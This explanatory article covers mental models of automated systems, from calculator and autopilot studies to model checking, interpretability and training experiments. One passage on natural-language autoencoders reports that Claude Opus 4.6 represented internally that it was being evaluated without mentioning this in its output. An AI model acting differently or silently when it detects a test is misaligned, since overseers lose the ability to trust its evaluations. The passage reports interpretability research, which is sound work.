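# Mental models of automated systems: what it means to understand how a system works, and how that understanding is measured

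## What a mental model of a system is

A mental model of a system is a person's beliefs about what the system contains, how its parts affect one another, and why it behaves as it does. Psychologists and engineers use the idea to explain how people operate machines whose workings they mostly cannot see, from pocket calculators to autopilots and AI agents. Doyle and Ford (1998), in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, trace it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry small working models of outside events in their heads and reason by running them.

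Two people can use the same machine equally well and hold different mental models of it. Suppose both add up receipts on a simple four-function calculator by pressing 2, plus, 3, plus, 4, equals, and both get 9. One believes the calculator stores everything and does the arithmetic only when someone presses equals. The other believes it updates a running total at every plus. Their totals will always match, but they expect different displays just after the second press of plus. The first person expects 3, and the second expects 5, which is what this kind of calculator shows.

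Real users differ in this way. In 1981 Mayer and Bayman asked students experienced with calculators to predict the results of various key sequences. Some thought the calculator did its arithmetic as soon as they pressed a number key, some when they pressed an operation key such as plus, and some only when they pressed equals. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* (1987), John Carroll and Judith Olson's review of research on what software users know, includes the study. Researchers still cite Carroll and Olson for a definition of "mental model".

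### Definitions, narrow and wide

Carroll and Olson describe a mental model as an elaborate structure in the user's mind that covers "what the system contains, how it works, and why it works that way". The user can also run the model, imagining an action and what would follow from it before trying it on the system.

They distinguish this from two simpler kinds of knowledge. One is a memorised sequence. To print a file on the Michigan Terminal System, an operating system of the time, many users typed two long command lines that made little sense to them, changing only the name of the file. Notes stuck to the side of the screen are a good clue that someone is working this way. The other is knowledge of methods, which the psychologists Card, Moran and Newell formalised as GOMS: goals, operators, methods and selection rules. For example, someone typing in corrections from a marked-up manuscript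 has the goal of reaching the next correction. The typist can use several methods, such as searching for a distinctive string, paging forward or moving the cursor, and chooses one based on how far away the correction seems to be.

A GOMS analysis predicts fairly accurately how long a practised user will take. But it includes no theory of what the software does inside, and it covers only performance without errors, while even skilled users spend at least a quarter of their time making errors and recovering from them. Carroll and Olson think a mental model is needed to fill these gaps, because it lets a user work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation and explain why an action had the result it had. They acknowledge that research on mental models, though it can account for errors, does not predict behaviour in much detail and had explained little about how people acquire the models or use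 them to choose an action. People undoubtedly have both kinds of knowledge, so the practical question is which kind a given user is relying on.

Rouse and Morris (1985) had already offered a wider definition in *On Looking into the Black Box*. They compared how different fields used the term "mental model", including cognitive science and the engineering study of manual control, and found surprisingly few explicit definitions but a fair amount of agreement about what mental models are for. They therefore defined mental models by their use, as the mechanisms by which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain its functioning and observed states, and predict its future states. Purpose means why the system exists and form means what it looks like, so knowing that a calculator is for arithmetic and has a grid of keys would count.

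Carroll and Olson drop both of these, arguing in a footnote that such information seems shallow and does not help anyone perform a task. This looks right for the two calculator users, since both know what the calculator is for and what it looks like, so neither fact distinguishes them. The narrower definition also helps with a difficulty that Rouse and Morris had raised. If everything a person knows about a system belongs to the mental model, research on mental models can only conclude that people need to know something to do their jobs. Rouse and Morris conceded that their definition did not remove this difficulty. Carroll and Olson's does not quite remove it either, but it gives researchers specific things to look for, namely the parts a user believes the system has, the effects those parts have, and the reasons the user would give.

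Doyle and Ford reviewed the definitions of mental models used in cognitive science and system dynamics (a field that simulates organisations and economies as webs of feedback) and found that they conflicted. The definitions differed on whether mental models are stable or fleeting, whether they are pictures or concepts, and whether people can report them or are unaware of them. But nearly all the cognitive science definitions shared the idea that a mental model's structure mirrors the structure the person *perceives* in the system, so a model can faithfully mirror what somebody wrongly thinks is there.

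Doyle and Ford also proposed that a mental model must contain at least two variables and two causal relationships. They would call anything smaller, such as the idea that more of X brings more of Y, a belief or an assumption. They chose this minimum with feedback loops in mind, so it need not apply to studies of lamps, but it is still a good reason not to infer a whole model from one answer.

Researchers still use the term "mental model" loosely. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop, still cite Carroll and Olson to define the term. They complain that researchers often use it interchangeably with "folk theories" (laypeople's informal accounts of how something works) and "sensemaking" (working out what is going on).

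### Whose model, and of what

Some of the confusion is about whose model the term refers to. Carroll and Olson point out that authors had used "mental model" for the user's idea of the software, the engineer's idea of the design, and the psychologist's idea of the user's memory. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman had offered a notation for separating such meanings in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983). The system itself is *t*, for target. The conceptual model, *C(t)*, is the account of the system that a designer, teacher or scientist draws up, and it should be accurate, consistent and complete. *M(t)* is the user's mental model, which develops through using the system. *C(M(t))* is the researcher's account of the user's mental model.

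For the calculator, *C(t)* would be a description of its registers (the places where it holds numbers) and of what each key does to them. *M(t)* is the first user's belief that the calculator calculates nothing until the user presses equals. *C(M(t))* is a researcher's possibly inaccurate description of that belief.

Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on several kinds of calculator and found a wide gap between *C(t)* and *M(t)*. Users cleared the machine before every new problem, even on the stack and algebraic calculators, which didn't need it, and they often pressed the CLEAR key several times. One explained that the calculator sometimes misses a press. Another thought the second and third presses might clear other registers, which was nearly right for the four-function calculator, since it needed two presses to clear everything.

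Norman attributed this to people's experience with other calculators, not to stupidity. Most of them had used several and mixed up their features, and pressing CLEAR a lot works on all of them, so users don't have to remember how each one differs. He concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, with boundaries vague enough that people confuse similar devices. Mental models also include the user's doubts. One woman wrote down partial results instead of using the calculator's memory because she was unsure what the clear button would erase. To explain her behavior, a record of her model would have to include how sure she was of each fact she would assert.

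Carroll and Olson make a further distinction, relevant to designers, between descriptive representations, which approximate what users know, and prescriptive ones, which set out what users should know. A diagram in a manual is prescriptive, so it may describe the system very well without matching any reader's mental model.

A diagram that somebody draws in an interview, or that a researcher draws afterwards, is only a representation of the person's mental model. Doyle and Ford suggest calling it a "cognitive map", because measurement errors are likely and the researcher's own assumptions can affect it. Every finding about mental models is therefore strictly a finding about the researcher's account, *C(M(t))*, rather than the mental model itself, *M(t)*. How closely the account can match the model is a hard question.

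### Structural and functional models

Users' models also differ in depth. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), a study of people using a music recommender, distinguishes two main kinds. People with a functional, or shallow, model know how to use a system but don't know in detail how it works. For example, someone who writes letters on a computer every day may have no idea what to do when it fails to power on. A structural, or deep, model includes how and why the system works. It is more complete than a functional model, though any part of it may be wrong.

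The scope of functional knowledge is not quite settled. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) defines functional knowledge as knowing both how to operate a device and what it is used for, so it includes the purpose that Carroll and Olson excluded.

A functional model differs from the "methods" that Carroll and Olson refused to call a mental model, though the two can look alike. A method links a goal to an action (to get a total, press equals), while a functional model links an action to a response (if I press equals now, the display will show 9). Only a functional model lets a user try an action mentally and predict the result. Kieras and Polson's computer simulations of software users had one component for how to carry out tasks and another for how the device responds. Carroll and Olson call the user's version of the second component a thin mental model.

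That second component was a state network, one of four forms of mental model in Carroll and Olson's review. A state network consists of the conditions a system can be in, usually the screens it can display, and the user actions that lead from one to another. A word-processor user might know that choosing "edit" from the opening menu brings up a request for a file name, and that typing the name brings up the document. This knowledge helps the user get back from an unexpected screen after a mistake, but it doesn't include the reasons one screen follows another.

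In a metaphor model, the user understands a new system by comparing it to one they already know. New users of text editors treated them as typewriters without being told to. This worked well for the letter keys, but the return key does something different on a word processor and kept causing trouble. Douglas and Moran compared text editors with typewriters key by key and found that people quickly learned the actions that matched a typewriter's, but kept making errors and pausing on those that didn't. A metaphor gives the user a reason for what happens, which a state network cannot, but the reason may be false. The researcher also has to find out what each user knows about typewriters.

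Another kind of model is the surrogate, which reproduces the system's responses exactly but is not assumed to produce them in the same way. A surrogate for a calculator could be a vast table listing every sequence of keys and the resulting display. Anyone who had memorised it could predict the display perfectly without knowing how the calculator works. One calculator might keep a running total in a register, while another stores every key pressed and recalculates the whole sum each time. If their displays always agree, the same table describes both and can't be used to tell them apart. It therefore can't explain why the display reads 5 after the second plus, since the reason is different for each calculator. Nor can it show what would happen if the running-total register failed, since only the first calculator has one.

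It is doubtful that anyone holds a surrogate in their head. Young, who introduced the term, found it very hard to construct an adequate one even for a handheld calculator, and Carroll and Olson wonder whether people ever manage it. The concept is useful as a limiting case, in which a person could predict a system's behavior perfectly in ordinary use while knowing nothing about how it works inside.

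The glass box is meant to combine the strengths of the surrogate and the metaphor. Mayer's example, from 1976, was a model of a simple programming language similar to BASIC, in which input was a ticket window and storage was a file cabinet. Learners could run the model to get exactly the right output and could also attach a meaning to each component. It is the closest of the four forms to a structural model. However, Mayer taught people this model rather than finding that they already had it, and Carroll and Olson note that glass boxes have mostly been prescriptive. They also suggest that mechanistic models may dominate the literature because researchers are good at describing them, and that people may well have other kinds.

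### Cause, intervention and the causal graph

The surrogate lacks the causal basis for its answers, and explaining that basis requires a definition of cause. A barometer falls when a storm is coming because air pressure drives both, so pushing the needle down won't bring on a storm. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which surveys theories that define a cause, roughly, as something that can be changed in order to change its effect.

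The change must be what philosophers call an *intervention*, a change made to one thing from outside, such that any effect on the second thing can only have come through the first. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and sets the needle to match, the needle and the storm will still coincide, because both depend on the pressure. Critics object that this definition is circular, since changing something already means causing it to change. Defenders of the modern version mostly accept that. They aim to spell out what a causal claim commits a person to, not to define causation in non-causal terms, and that is enough for studying users' beliefs.

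A gas grill makes a convenient system to draw, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) works through one. Take the gas as connected and the meat as already on the grill, and four parts remain: the knob, the igniter, the flame and the meat. A *causal graph* of them has three arrows:

knob → flame
igniter → flame
flame → meat

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the igniter is 1 if someone presses it and 0 if not. The flame equals the knob setting multiplied by the igniter, and the meat comes out raw, rare, medium or well done at a flame of 0, 1, 2 or 3.

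An arrow means that intervening on the first part can change the second while the other parts are held fixed at some setting, though not necessarily at every setting. The knob is a cause of the flame even though turning it does nothing to the flame if nobody presses the igniter. A missing arrow means there is no direct effect, so without an arrow from igniter to meat, pressing the igniter can affect the meat only through the flame. An arrow is direct only relative to the list of parts. If the gas supply is added to the list, the knob acts on the gas, which acts on the flame. The graph leaves out the multiplication, so two people could draw the same three arrows and still disagree about how hot the grill gets.

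A surrogate for this grill needs eight rows, one for each combination of four knob settings and two igniter states. It is always right in ordinary use. But if somebody leaves the knob at off, pours in a little kerosene and lights a low flame with a match, the row for "knob off, igniter not pressed" predicts raw meat, and the meat comes out rare. A person who has the graph in mind predicts this correctly, because setting the flame from outside breaks the two arrows that lead into it but not the one that leads out. In the equations, "flame = 1" replaces "flame = knob × igniter", and the one for the meat stays the same.

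The same operation gives sense to a *counterfactual* question, one about what would have happened if something had been different. If the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare. Nothing follows about the knob, because we imagine the flame at low without changing what came before it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example that is easy to get wrong. A small fire starts in a barn and the sprinkler puts it out. Would the barn have burned down if the sprinkler had not worked? Someone who merely *saw* an idle sprinkler could reasonably guess that there was no fire, but someone imagining the sprinkler disabled must assume that the fire still started. Experiments by Sloman and Lagnado found that people do reason about such cases in the second way, which is some reason to think that causal graphs reflect how people actually reason.

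In *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine that a desk lamp's outlet was gone and to say whether the bulb would still give light. People can answer this without knowing any electrical theory. A "no" means that the person believes the outlet affects the bulb, directly or through something in between, such as the cord.

It is less certain that people use "cause" the way interventionists do. Some philosophers hold that a cause must pass something, such as energy, to its effect, and Tatlidil and colleagues cite evidence from Lombrozo that people lean towards this kind of mechanistic view when they think about physical systems. Someone might then agree that the bulb goes dark without the outlet, but still want to hear about the current before they consider the lamp explained. Asking users what would happen if a part were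 removed shows which parts they think depend on which, but it may not show what they think passes between those parts.

The same vocabulary applies fairly easily to software. Sanchez and colleagues describe a user who believes that a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits a programmer's files, cannot read anything named in a project's .gitignore file. That file lists what version-control software should leave out of its records. The user has in effect drawn an arrow from the list to what the agent can read. If the real system has no such arrow, private data may go to an outside company while the agent appears to work well. The user could expose the mistake with an intervention, by adding a harmless file to the list, asking the agent what the file contains, and seeing whether it can still answer.

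## Comparing a user's model with the system itself

To judge whether a user's beliefs about a system are correct, a researcher needs a *reference model*, an account of the system to compare them with. This is usually Norman's conceptual model, *C(t)*. The researcher also has to choose how detailed the reference model should be and what counts as a match between it and a user's statement. Careful researchers can make these choices differently and give the same user different scores.

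### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, a study of the explanations that a music recommender gives its users, borrow two terms from logic. Logicians call a system of proof sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. By analogy, an explanation is sound to the extent that its content is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system. The terms carry over to users' beliefs. Where a researcher can count the beliefs, both become proportions:

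soundness = correct beliefs ÷ all the user's beliefs

completeness = correct beliefs ÷ all the facts in the reference model

The reference model for the gas grill has three arrows (knob → flame, igniter → flame, flame → meat). One cook has only used grills that someone else lit, and she has never heard of an igniter. She believes that the knob affects the flame and the flame affects the meat, so her soundness is 2/2 (100%) and her completeness is 2/3 (67%). A second cook's model includes all three arrows, but he also thinks that turning the knob sets off the igniter and that fat dripping from the meat makes the flame flare up. His completeness is 3/3 (100%) and his soundness is 3/5 (60%).

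Fat does make real grills flare up, so his belief about it counts as an error only because the reference model leaves it out. Adding an arrow from meat to flame would raise his soundness to 4/5 and lower her completeness to 2/4, even though neither cook's beliefs would have changed.

A more detailed reference model causes a different problem. Suppose the researcher replaces "knob → flame" with a chain in which the knob opens a valve, the valve lets gas through and the gas feeds the flame. The first cook's belief that the knob affects the flame no longer matches any single arrow. Under a strict matching rule, the belief counts as wrong and her soundness drops to 50%. Under a lenient rule that accepts one arrow in place of a chain, her soundness stays at 100%. The lenient rule seems fairer here, since turning the knob does change the flame.

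Kulesza and colleagues gave each participant a single score, the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Before conversion, the first cook would get 2 and the second 1. But someone who made five correct statements and three incorrect ones would also get 2, so you can't tell from the score whether a person knows little or believes a lot of false things.

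Somebody also has to decide which statements are correct. In this study, two researchers separately coded two full transcripts. Both applied 83% of the codes that either one used, which is good agreement for work of this kind, but only one of them applied the other 17%. One researcher then coded the remaining transcripts alone.

Researchers who ask people to draw causal graphs also use measures such as hit rates and discrimination scores. All these measures usually weight every arrow equally. Yet the first cook, whose model omits the igniter, won't be able to cook the first time she has to light a grill herself, while a cook who knows nothing about dripping fat may do fine for years. To find the gaps that matter, a researcher has to compare what the user would expect at each step with what the system would do.

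### Running two state machines side by side

A state machine is like a state network, except that any event, not only a user's action, can move the system from one state to another. In *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, Olson suggests that researchers draw the user's network, compare it with the system's actual network and measure what the user still has to learn by the missing pieces. This method again counts pieces, but around 2000 Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel developed a comparison that looks for the consequences of the differences.

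Their method needs descriptions of four things: the machine's full behaviour, the user's task, the interface and the user's model. The task determines which differences between states the user has to keep track of. The interface is what the user can see and do. The user's model comes from the manual and other information given to users.

An invented room heater is enough to show the steps. It has one button, and a panel that displays the current heat.

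| State | Heat | After a button press | After an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | none | Low | Off |
| Low | low | High | Low |
| High | high | Off | Resting |
| Resting | low | Off | Resting |

According to the manual, which mentions only three states, the button steps the heater from off to low to high and back to off, and the heater drops from high to low after an hour. The user's task is to get the heat they want, so the two descriptions have to agree about the heat.

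The comparison starts with the machine and the user's model both in their starting state, off. It then applies each possible event to both at once. One press moves both to low, and another moves both to high. After an hour, the machine is resting and the user's model is at low. These states differ, but both give low heat, so there is no mismatch yet. At the next press, the machine turns off, while the user expects high. The procedure records this mismatch and continues until it has tried every event from every pair of states it can reach.

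Degani and Heymann look for three kinds of mismatch. The first is an *error state*, in which the machine's condition differs from the one in the user's model in a way that matters to the task. The heater ends up in one. The second is a response that the machine makes but the user's model lacks, which makes the model incomplete. This could happen if the manual left out that a press at high turns the heater off. The third is a response that the user's model includes but the machine lacks, which makes the model unsound. This could happen if the manual described a boost from holding the button down and the heater had no such function. Either fault can lead to an error state.

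Even a user who had memorised the heater's manual perfectly would be surprised by what the heater does, so the fault here lies in the manual or the machine. The method therefore mostly tests designs and instructions. Engineers call it formal verification. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes this as a mathematical proof that a suitably scaled model of a system does or does not have some desirable property. The proof applies only to the model, so the comparison won't reveal a sticky button on the real heater.

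### The altitude-capture surprise

An autopilot has many *modes*, and the same input can have different effects in different modes. In a NASA study, twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain was cleared to climb from 2,100 feet to 5,000. He set 5,000 feet as the target, which armed the autopilot's capture function to level the aircraft off there, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that holds a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot began levelling off, and a tenth of a second after that he set the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. The aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a warning sounded.

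The capture function had armed, but the autopilot had then disarmed it. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) tested whether a computer could find this problem from a description of the autopilot alone. Model checking is an automated search through every state a system can reach.

Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables. One is the pitch mode, which controls how the aircraft climbs and has four values:

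- vertical speed, which climbs at a chosen rate
- airspeed, which climbs at whatever rate keeps the speed constant
- altitude capture, which flies the curve that levels the aircraft off
- altitude hold, which stays at the current altitude

The other variable is whether the capture function is armed. If it is armed when the aircraft nears the target altitude, the autopilot switches the pitch mode to altitude capture and disarms the function. If the pilot then selects vertical speed or airspeed, the aircraft leaves the levelling-off curve and nothing stops the climb at the target altitude. The only warning of this vulnerable condition is that the letters "ALT" disappear from a small window.

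In the pilot's simpler model, the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, and the capture function determines whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, the function stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot cancels it. The model has no separate mode for altitude capture and needs only one variable, armed or not armed, to track the limit.

Rushby also needed a matching rule, since the two descriptions use "armed" differently. The pilot's variable should be "armed" exactly when the real autopilot either has the function armed or is in altitude capture mode. In both of those conditions the autopilot is set to level off at the target. The program then tried the possible events in different orders and found this sequence:

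| Event | Pitch mode | Real function | Pilot's model | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vertical speed | not armed | not armed | yes |
| Pilot presses the capture button | vertical speed | armed | armed | yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | altitude capture | not armed | armed | yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | not armed | armed | no |

This is essentially what happened to the captain. The search took about a quarter of a second on a desktop computer of the time. The captain's remark also fits the pilot's model. In that model, an armed function can't disarm itself early, so a pilot whose aircraft fails to level off would naturally conclude that the function never armed.

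Repairing the design took several attempts. Leveson and Palmer, who had already found the trap by examining a specification by hand, proposed leaving the function armed during altitude capture and disarming it only when the autopilot enters altitude hold. With this change, the aircraft still levels off at the right height if a pilot selects vertical speed near the target. But when Rushby checked the new design with the program, he found that a pilot who pressed altitude hold partway through the climb would now disarm the function without expecting to. He changed the design so that pressing hold only suspends the function.

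The next run found a third surprise. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during the levelling-off curve would expect to cancel the capture, but the aircraft would keep levelling off. Rushby did not think the best solution was obvious, and for simplicity he made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode. The program then found no errors in any of the seven reachable states.

That last result is a little weaker than it looks, because the line that makes the autopilot ignore the button also stops the press from changing the pilot's variable. The program therefore assumes the pilot knows that the button does nothing at that moment, but the original pilot's model has no altitude capture mode, so it gives the pilot no way to know when that is. A pilot who still thinks the press cancels the capture would be surprised, and the check would not detect it.

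Rushby acknowledges two other limits. He did not know whether his description matched the real autopilots, and he used a plausible mental model rather than one taken from a particular pilot. The check can show that pilots with a given model will run into trouble, but a study of actual pilots is needed to show how many have that model. Simulator trials use real pilots but can cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences, so the two approaches find different problems. For this reason, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later combined model checking with simulated agents in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*.

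### When a small model is enough

The repaired autopilot has seven reachable states. Leaving aside the ignored button, the pilot can follow the capture function with a mental model that has only two. That model would score low on completeness if it were compared with a full list of the autopilot's states and transitions, even though the missing details cause no trouble in flying.

The pilot's model left out altitude capture. Before the repair, this omission could lead the pilot to send the aircraft through its assigned altitude by selecting a new climb mode near it. After the repair, selecting a new climb mode there no longer had that effect, and the pilot could safely think of altitude capture as part of how the autopilot reaches the assigned altitude. Whether an omission is harmless therefore depends on the system as well as the user.

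A user can treat two states as one if they look the same for the purposes of the task and if every event leads from them to states that also look the same. The heater's low and resting states both give low heat, but a press leads from low to high and from resting to off, so merging them is a mistake. If the manufacturer changed the heater so that a press from resting also led to high, the manual's three-state model would be correct as written.

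A model that is adequate for one task can leave out too much for another. Someone repairing the heater needs to know that the resting state exists, and so does a user who wants to know why the heat has dropped, even if that user never presses the wrong button. A check on mode changes also covers only the events in the description, and a component failure may cause two states that are equivalent in ordinary use to behave differently.

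A good display can reduce what the user has to remember. Rushby added a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the capture function is armed, and the program found numerous errors. He then added a light that shows whether it is armed, and had the pilot check the light before every action. The pilot's model then agreed with the autopilot after each action. But Degani and Heymann found an autopilot in service whose displays did not let pilots predict accurately what some of their actions would do.

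Rushby suggests using the size of the smallest adequate model as a measure of a system's complexity. If the smallest adequate model of an autopilot still needs a large number of states, the autopilot may be too complicated for people to operate reliably. Comparing a pilot's model of one aircraft with the behaviour of another could also show what pilots need to relearn when they change aircraft types.

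### Learned systems

The heater and the autopilot have reference models because somebody designed their modes. The developers of a neural network, such as the large language model behind a chatbot or AI agent, choose its architecture and training data, but the training process sets the numerical weights that determine what it does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, whereas nobody writes a generative AI system's behaviour in this way.

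In one sense the developers have a perfect reference model, because they have every weight and can change any of them and run the network again. But users don't have beliefs about weights. A user might believe that a chatbot gave a cautious answer because the question mentioned a child, and nothing in a list of weights can be matched directly with that belief. The developers don't have a causal account at the level of detail people use to think about the system.

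Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have tried to supply a specification for these networks. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the Anthropic team's main long-term aim was to understand networks' mechanisms fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Success would have produced something close to one. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, and towards describing models' cognition at different levels of abstraction.

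Much of the reason for the shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering is urgency. Lindsey reports that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs and written reasoning may miss more. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The work on levels of abstraction is the promising part for anyone who wants to score users' beliefs, because a description can be useful without covering every mechanism.

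Some researchers are more hopeful about a full account. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it is now possible to understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, they could make sense of 99 to 100% of them. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers will have a readable list of parts, but to check the belief about the child they would still have to find out which parts made the answer cautious.

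For now, researchers have to use partial reference models. The most dependable ones cover the parts of a system that people designed. For example, whether a coding agent can read a file listed in .gitignore depends largely on the software and permissions around the neural network, so researchers can check whether a user's belief about it is correct. Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender that chose artists using the 15 listeners most similar to each participant, and chose songs using 100 decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no questions. A training program produced the trees, but the researchers had put the whole process together, so they could also mark statements about how it worked.

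Researchers have also worked out parts of the mechanism for a few narrow behaviours. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* gives the example of a task in which a language model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a two-digit year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien partly reverse-engineered how GPT-2, an early language model, makes the second year later than the first. Their findings could serve as a reference model for a user's beliefs about how GPT-2 completes such sentences, though few users will have any such beliefs.

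For most other questions, the best available reference is an experiment on the system's behaviour. To check the belief about the child, a researcher could intervene on the input by asking the chatbot the question many times with the child mentioned and many times without, keeping everything else the same, and compare how often the answers are cautious. If the rates differ, mentioning the child affects the caution, and the user was right. The experiment doesn't show how the mention leads to the caution, so it can test a functional model but not most of a structural one.

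A simpler model that imitates the network would be risky as an answer key, because a user who had noticed something real that the simpler model leaves out would lose marks for it. Kulesza and colleagues made two simpler models to imitate their 100 decision trees. They trained a single tree, and then a tree with only one question, on the answers that the 100 trees gave. They deliberately used these as explanations with reduced soundness.

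A newer method translates the network's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a language model together. One turns a set of activations (the numbers inside the network at a given moment) into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. If the description loses too much information, the reconstruction is worse. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output.

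With descriptions like these, a researcher could begin to check a user's belief that a model had recognised a test. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Even a true description shows only that the information was present in the activations. To find out whether that information changed the answer, a researcher would have to alter the activations and run the model again.

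## Experiments that teach people how a device works

A researcher with a complete reference model of a device can teach the model to some people, withhold it from others, and see which group operates the device better. Kieras and Bovair (1983) ran two experiments of this kind in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*. They invented the device, so no participant could already know how it worked.

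### The phaser panel

The device was a panel with a power switch, a selector knob with three settings, two firing buttons and four indicator lights. A laboratory computer simulated everything behind it. The task was always to make the last light flash, and the rote group learned nothing more about the panel's purpose. The model group learned that it controlled the "phaser bank", or energy weapon, of the starship in *Star Trek*. They also studied a block diagram of the parts behind the panel, through which energy flows in this order:

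ship's power → energy booster → main and secondary accumulators → phaser bank

The power switch lets energy into the booster, which feeds both accumulators. The selector determines which accumulator can discharge into the phaser bank, and its neutral setting blocks both. Each accumulator has its own firing button, which works only when the selector is set to that accumulator. The booster and the main accumulator each have a light that comes on only if the part is receiving energy and working. The secondary accumulator has no light. The training included almost nothing about how these parts worked inside.

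The model group had to answer all twelve questions on a multiple-choice quiz correctly before continuing. Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for faults.

| Told to fire with | Failed part | Booster and main accumulator lights | Trained procedure | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | none | both on | fire main | none |
| Main | booster | both off | try main, report fault | report at once |
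| Main | main accumulator | only booster on | try main, fire secondary | fire secondary at once |
| Main | both accumulators | only booster on | try main, try secondary, report fault | skip main |
| Main | phaser bank | both on | try main, report fault | none |
| Secondary | none | both on | fire secondary | none |
| Secondary | booster | both off | try secondary, report fault | report at once |
| Secondary | secondary accumulator | both on | try secondary, fire main | none |
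| Secondary | both accumulators | only booster on | try secondary, report fault | none |
| Secondary | secondary accumulator and phaser bank | both on | try secondary, try main, report fault | none |

Kieras and Bovair deliberately made four of the procedures inefficient by having people learn to press a button even though the lights already showed that pressing it was useless. The rote group learned the same steps as the model group, but without an explanation of which part had failed.

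### Learning the procedures by rote or with a model

In the first experiment, each group had 20 people. The computer prompted each step of a procedure, and the person then had to perform the whole procedure from memory. After three correct performances in a row, the computer moved on to the next procedure. The model group took an average of 194 seconds per procedure, compared with 270 for the rote group.

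Most of the difference came from three procedures. One was the first procedure people learned, which took the model group 260 seconds and the rote group 427. In the other two, one accumulator fails and the person has to switch to the other. When the secondary accumulator had failed, for example, the model group learned what to do in 137 seconds and the rote group in 380. Switching accumulators is obvious to someone who has seen the diagram, but to everyone else it is a string of arbitrary steps. The groups did not differ reliably on the other seven procedures.

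The model group saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures but had already spent 1,141 seconds learning the model. A trainer who only wanted people to finish the course quickly would have done better to leave the model out.

The benefits came afterwards, when Kieras and Bovair took the diagram away and tested everyone three times: straight after training, again with a request to shorten the procedures where possible, and a week later. Over the three tests, the model group used a correct procedure 80% of the time and the rote group 67%. After a week, the gap in accuracy was smaller (79% against 71%), but the model group took a shortcut 48% of the times one was possible, compared with 16% for the rote group. The model group also took about 17 seconds to carry out a procedure as taught, compared with 20 for the rote group.

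Learning the model made people more likely to make the error of reporting a fault without first pressing any firing button. This accounted for 28% of the model group's errors and 5% of the rote group's, or roughly 49 cases against 15. Perhaps the model group trusted conclusions drawn from the lights too readily. The result counts against the idea that the *Star Trek* story had simply made the model group more motivated, since motivation alone should not produce more errors of a particular kind.

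People who had learned the model did not always use it. If the main accumulator's light is on and the phasers still don't fire, the phaser bank must be broken, so there is no point in trying the secondary accumulator. But 80% of the model group tried it, as did 90% of the rote group. Kieras and Bovair think people in both groups had merged the fault procedures into a simple rule: try the accumulator you were told to use, then the other one, then report a fault.

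### Working out the procedures

If the model helps because people can work out the steps from it, it should help a lot when nobody teaches them the steps. In the second experiment, ten people, five in each group, had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. This time the model group could look at the diagram throughout.

Firing with the main accumulator and shutting down takes at least seven actions, and the model group took 7.4 on average on their first attempt. Four of the five people in the rote group found the secondary accumulator's procedure first, because its setting comes first on the knob. That procedure needs only five actions, but they took 26.

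Everyone then worked through the eight faults at least twice. Over the first two runs, the model group averaged 8.8 actions per fault and the rote group averaged 16.9. By a third run, the rote group had come down to 8.2, about the same as the model group on its second. The model had saved people a lot of searching, but it did not give them better procedures in the end. However, time ran out for three of the five people in the rote group before the experimenter judged their performance stable.

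The groups also searched differently. Over the first two runs, 89% of the model group's button presses made sense according to the diagram, compared with 50% of the rote group's. People in the rote group would press the main button with the selector on secondary, or press a button with the selector in neutral. The one person in the model group who wasted actions on the first task tried to fire with the power off to see whether the accumulators still held a charge.

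People's spoken comments fit this. The model group explained their actions by referring to the parts in the diagram, while the rote group talked about working from left to right or trying what was left. Some of the rote group formed false rules, such as that the device would not work twice in a row, and three of the five suspected the experimenter of tricking them.

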